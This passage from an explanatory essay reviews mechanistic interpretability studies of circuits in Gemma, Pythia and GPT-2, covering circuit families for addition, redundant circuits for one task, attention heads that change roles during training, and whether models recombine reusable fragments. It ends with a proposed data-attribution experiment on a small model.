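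In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) compared the circuits Gemma-2-2B uses to add two numbers of one to eight digits each, across all 64 combinations of lengths. The circuits formed about five families. Sums with a longer first number mostly used a different circuit from sums with a longer second number, although a general rule for addition would treat them alike. Swapping the lengths also sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

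But the count of five families depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. With a loose standard, all 64 combinations belonged to one family. As Sun tightened the standard, the number of families approached 64. The link with accuracy is a correlation, but it suggests that this model had several partial methods for addition that shared some components.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

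The opposite mistake is to find two circuits where there is only one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task that needs the same skill as the "Zorald Pfaff" example. They varied only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were also bigger. These differences could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models copy rare words in a special way.

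But connections that appeared in the circuit for only one group of words helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as they helped the original group. Repeating the search on the same kind of words gave a different circuit each time. In the largest model, two such circuits had an overlap of 0.39, hardly more than the 0.37 for circuits from different groups. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of a circuit's performance, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was too unstable to use. Previous-token heads and induction heads were common in this shared core.

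Makou and colleagues also exchanged the models' internal activity between prompts with rare words and prompts with common ones. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time. This worked best in late layers, where the answer is nearly ready, so the test gives less information about how the models find the answer than the exchange of connections does.

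To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token of each prompt determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the trained models, disabling attention heads disrupted the copying but not the table answers, and disabling MLP layers did the reverse. The tests clearly separated the two rules. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Researchers could use a similar comparison to distinguish a memorised shortcut from a two-step route.

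The study also found a problem with a common way to score circuits, which keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the search didn't select. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of one shared core by 85 percentage points. Counts of shared attention heads therefore need support from interventions, which Merullo and colleagues provided for their two tasks in GPT-2 Medium.

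Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the same task but differ as much as possible. The task was to work out which of two people received something. After finding one circuit, they penalised the search for choosing the same connections again. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time when run without the rest of the network. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and still found other good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

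When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed either circuit and left everything else in place, the model chose the right name only about 46% of the time, no better than guessing. This suggests that the model doesn't contain two complete copies of the mechanism. Nearly all of the other circuit was still there, so a complete second copy should have let the model choose the right name, unless the 96 shared connections were essential or the rest of the network interfered. The two circuits may instead be different parts of one widely distributed computation. This would fit the researchers' conclusion that a task doesn't have one privileged circuit, even though each circuit they find has a real effect.

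### Components that change jobs during training

Even in a single model, the components that do a job can change during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained on 300 billion tokens. In the model with 160 million parameters, one attention head learned to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped doing so at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday", lost this ability late in training, just as a head in the last layer became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

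For the task with two names, Tigges and colleagues also measured how much the model depended on each step of the method, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. Once the circuit had formed, each step's importance stayed fairly stable, even as different heads came to perform them. Larger models used broadly the same steps. The researchers caution that these findings may not hold for harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

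Such changes make a circuit's origins harder to trace. One head might perform a step until the middle of training, when another takes over. Tracing the second head's training data would show why that head learned the step, but could miss the texts from which the model first learned it. Samples that were influential for one induction head also strengthened the others, so the ability to copy may have a more stable origin than any particular head.

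### Defining a fragment by what it does

These results rule out a literal version of the recombination view, in which a model has a fixed list of fragments, each a particular set of heads and neurons. Nobody can give a definite count of a model's fragments if the number depends on the method, the examples and the standard of similarity. Combinations may still greatly outnumber fragments, but a figure such as "half a million pairs from a thousand fragments" is only an illustration.

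Defenders can reply that a fragment's function matters more than its exact components. The step from Texas to Austin is the same step if a different attention head performs it, just as a program can run on different computers. The results on training and on copying support this reply. Li and Subramani also consider that broad sharing may be "a feature, not a bug", because general-purpose machinery could help a model handle new situations.

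This reply is convincing only where researchers have tested the function inside the model, as with the swap from Texas to California. Recalling an answer and working it out in two steps would count as the same function if we looked only at the output. If defenders count any two circuits with the same output as one fragment, no result could contradict them.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

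Researchers could combine data attribution with interventions by tracing the effect of an intervention instead of a particular head. An experiment on a small model might go like this:

1. Invent a world of towns, regions and regional flowers. State each town's region and each region's flower in separate documents. Add two-hop questions about some of the towns, since models need practice at joining facts, and hold out the rest.
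2. Train a model on these documents and save copies along the way. In each copy, replace the internal representation of one region with that of another, and measure how much the score of the new region's flower rises.
3. Average this rise over many towns and put it into the influence formula in place of the output's probability. Rank the documents by how much each one would change it.
4. Train new models without the highest-ranked documents. For comparison, train others without the same number of random documents.
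5. Repeat the replacement in the new models and search every layer for the step, because different components may now perform it.

The experiment would also need a control like the one Makou and colleagues used. A special token could make the model ignore regions and answer from a memorised list that gives each town an arbitrary flower. Replacing the region should then have little effect, and tracing the answer should lead to that town's entry in the list.

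If the recombination view is right, documents about a region's flower should rank highly for ordinary questions even if they mention no town. Practice questions about other towns in the region should also rank highly, because they train the later layers to use the fact about the flower, so their presence would not show that the model was adapting old questions. Removing documents would be more informative. If removing one group of documents weakened the step for every town in the region, including the held-out ones, those documents had built a shared fragment. If each town's answer depended on a different few documents, the model had probably learned a separate link for each town.
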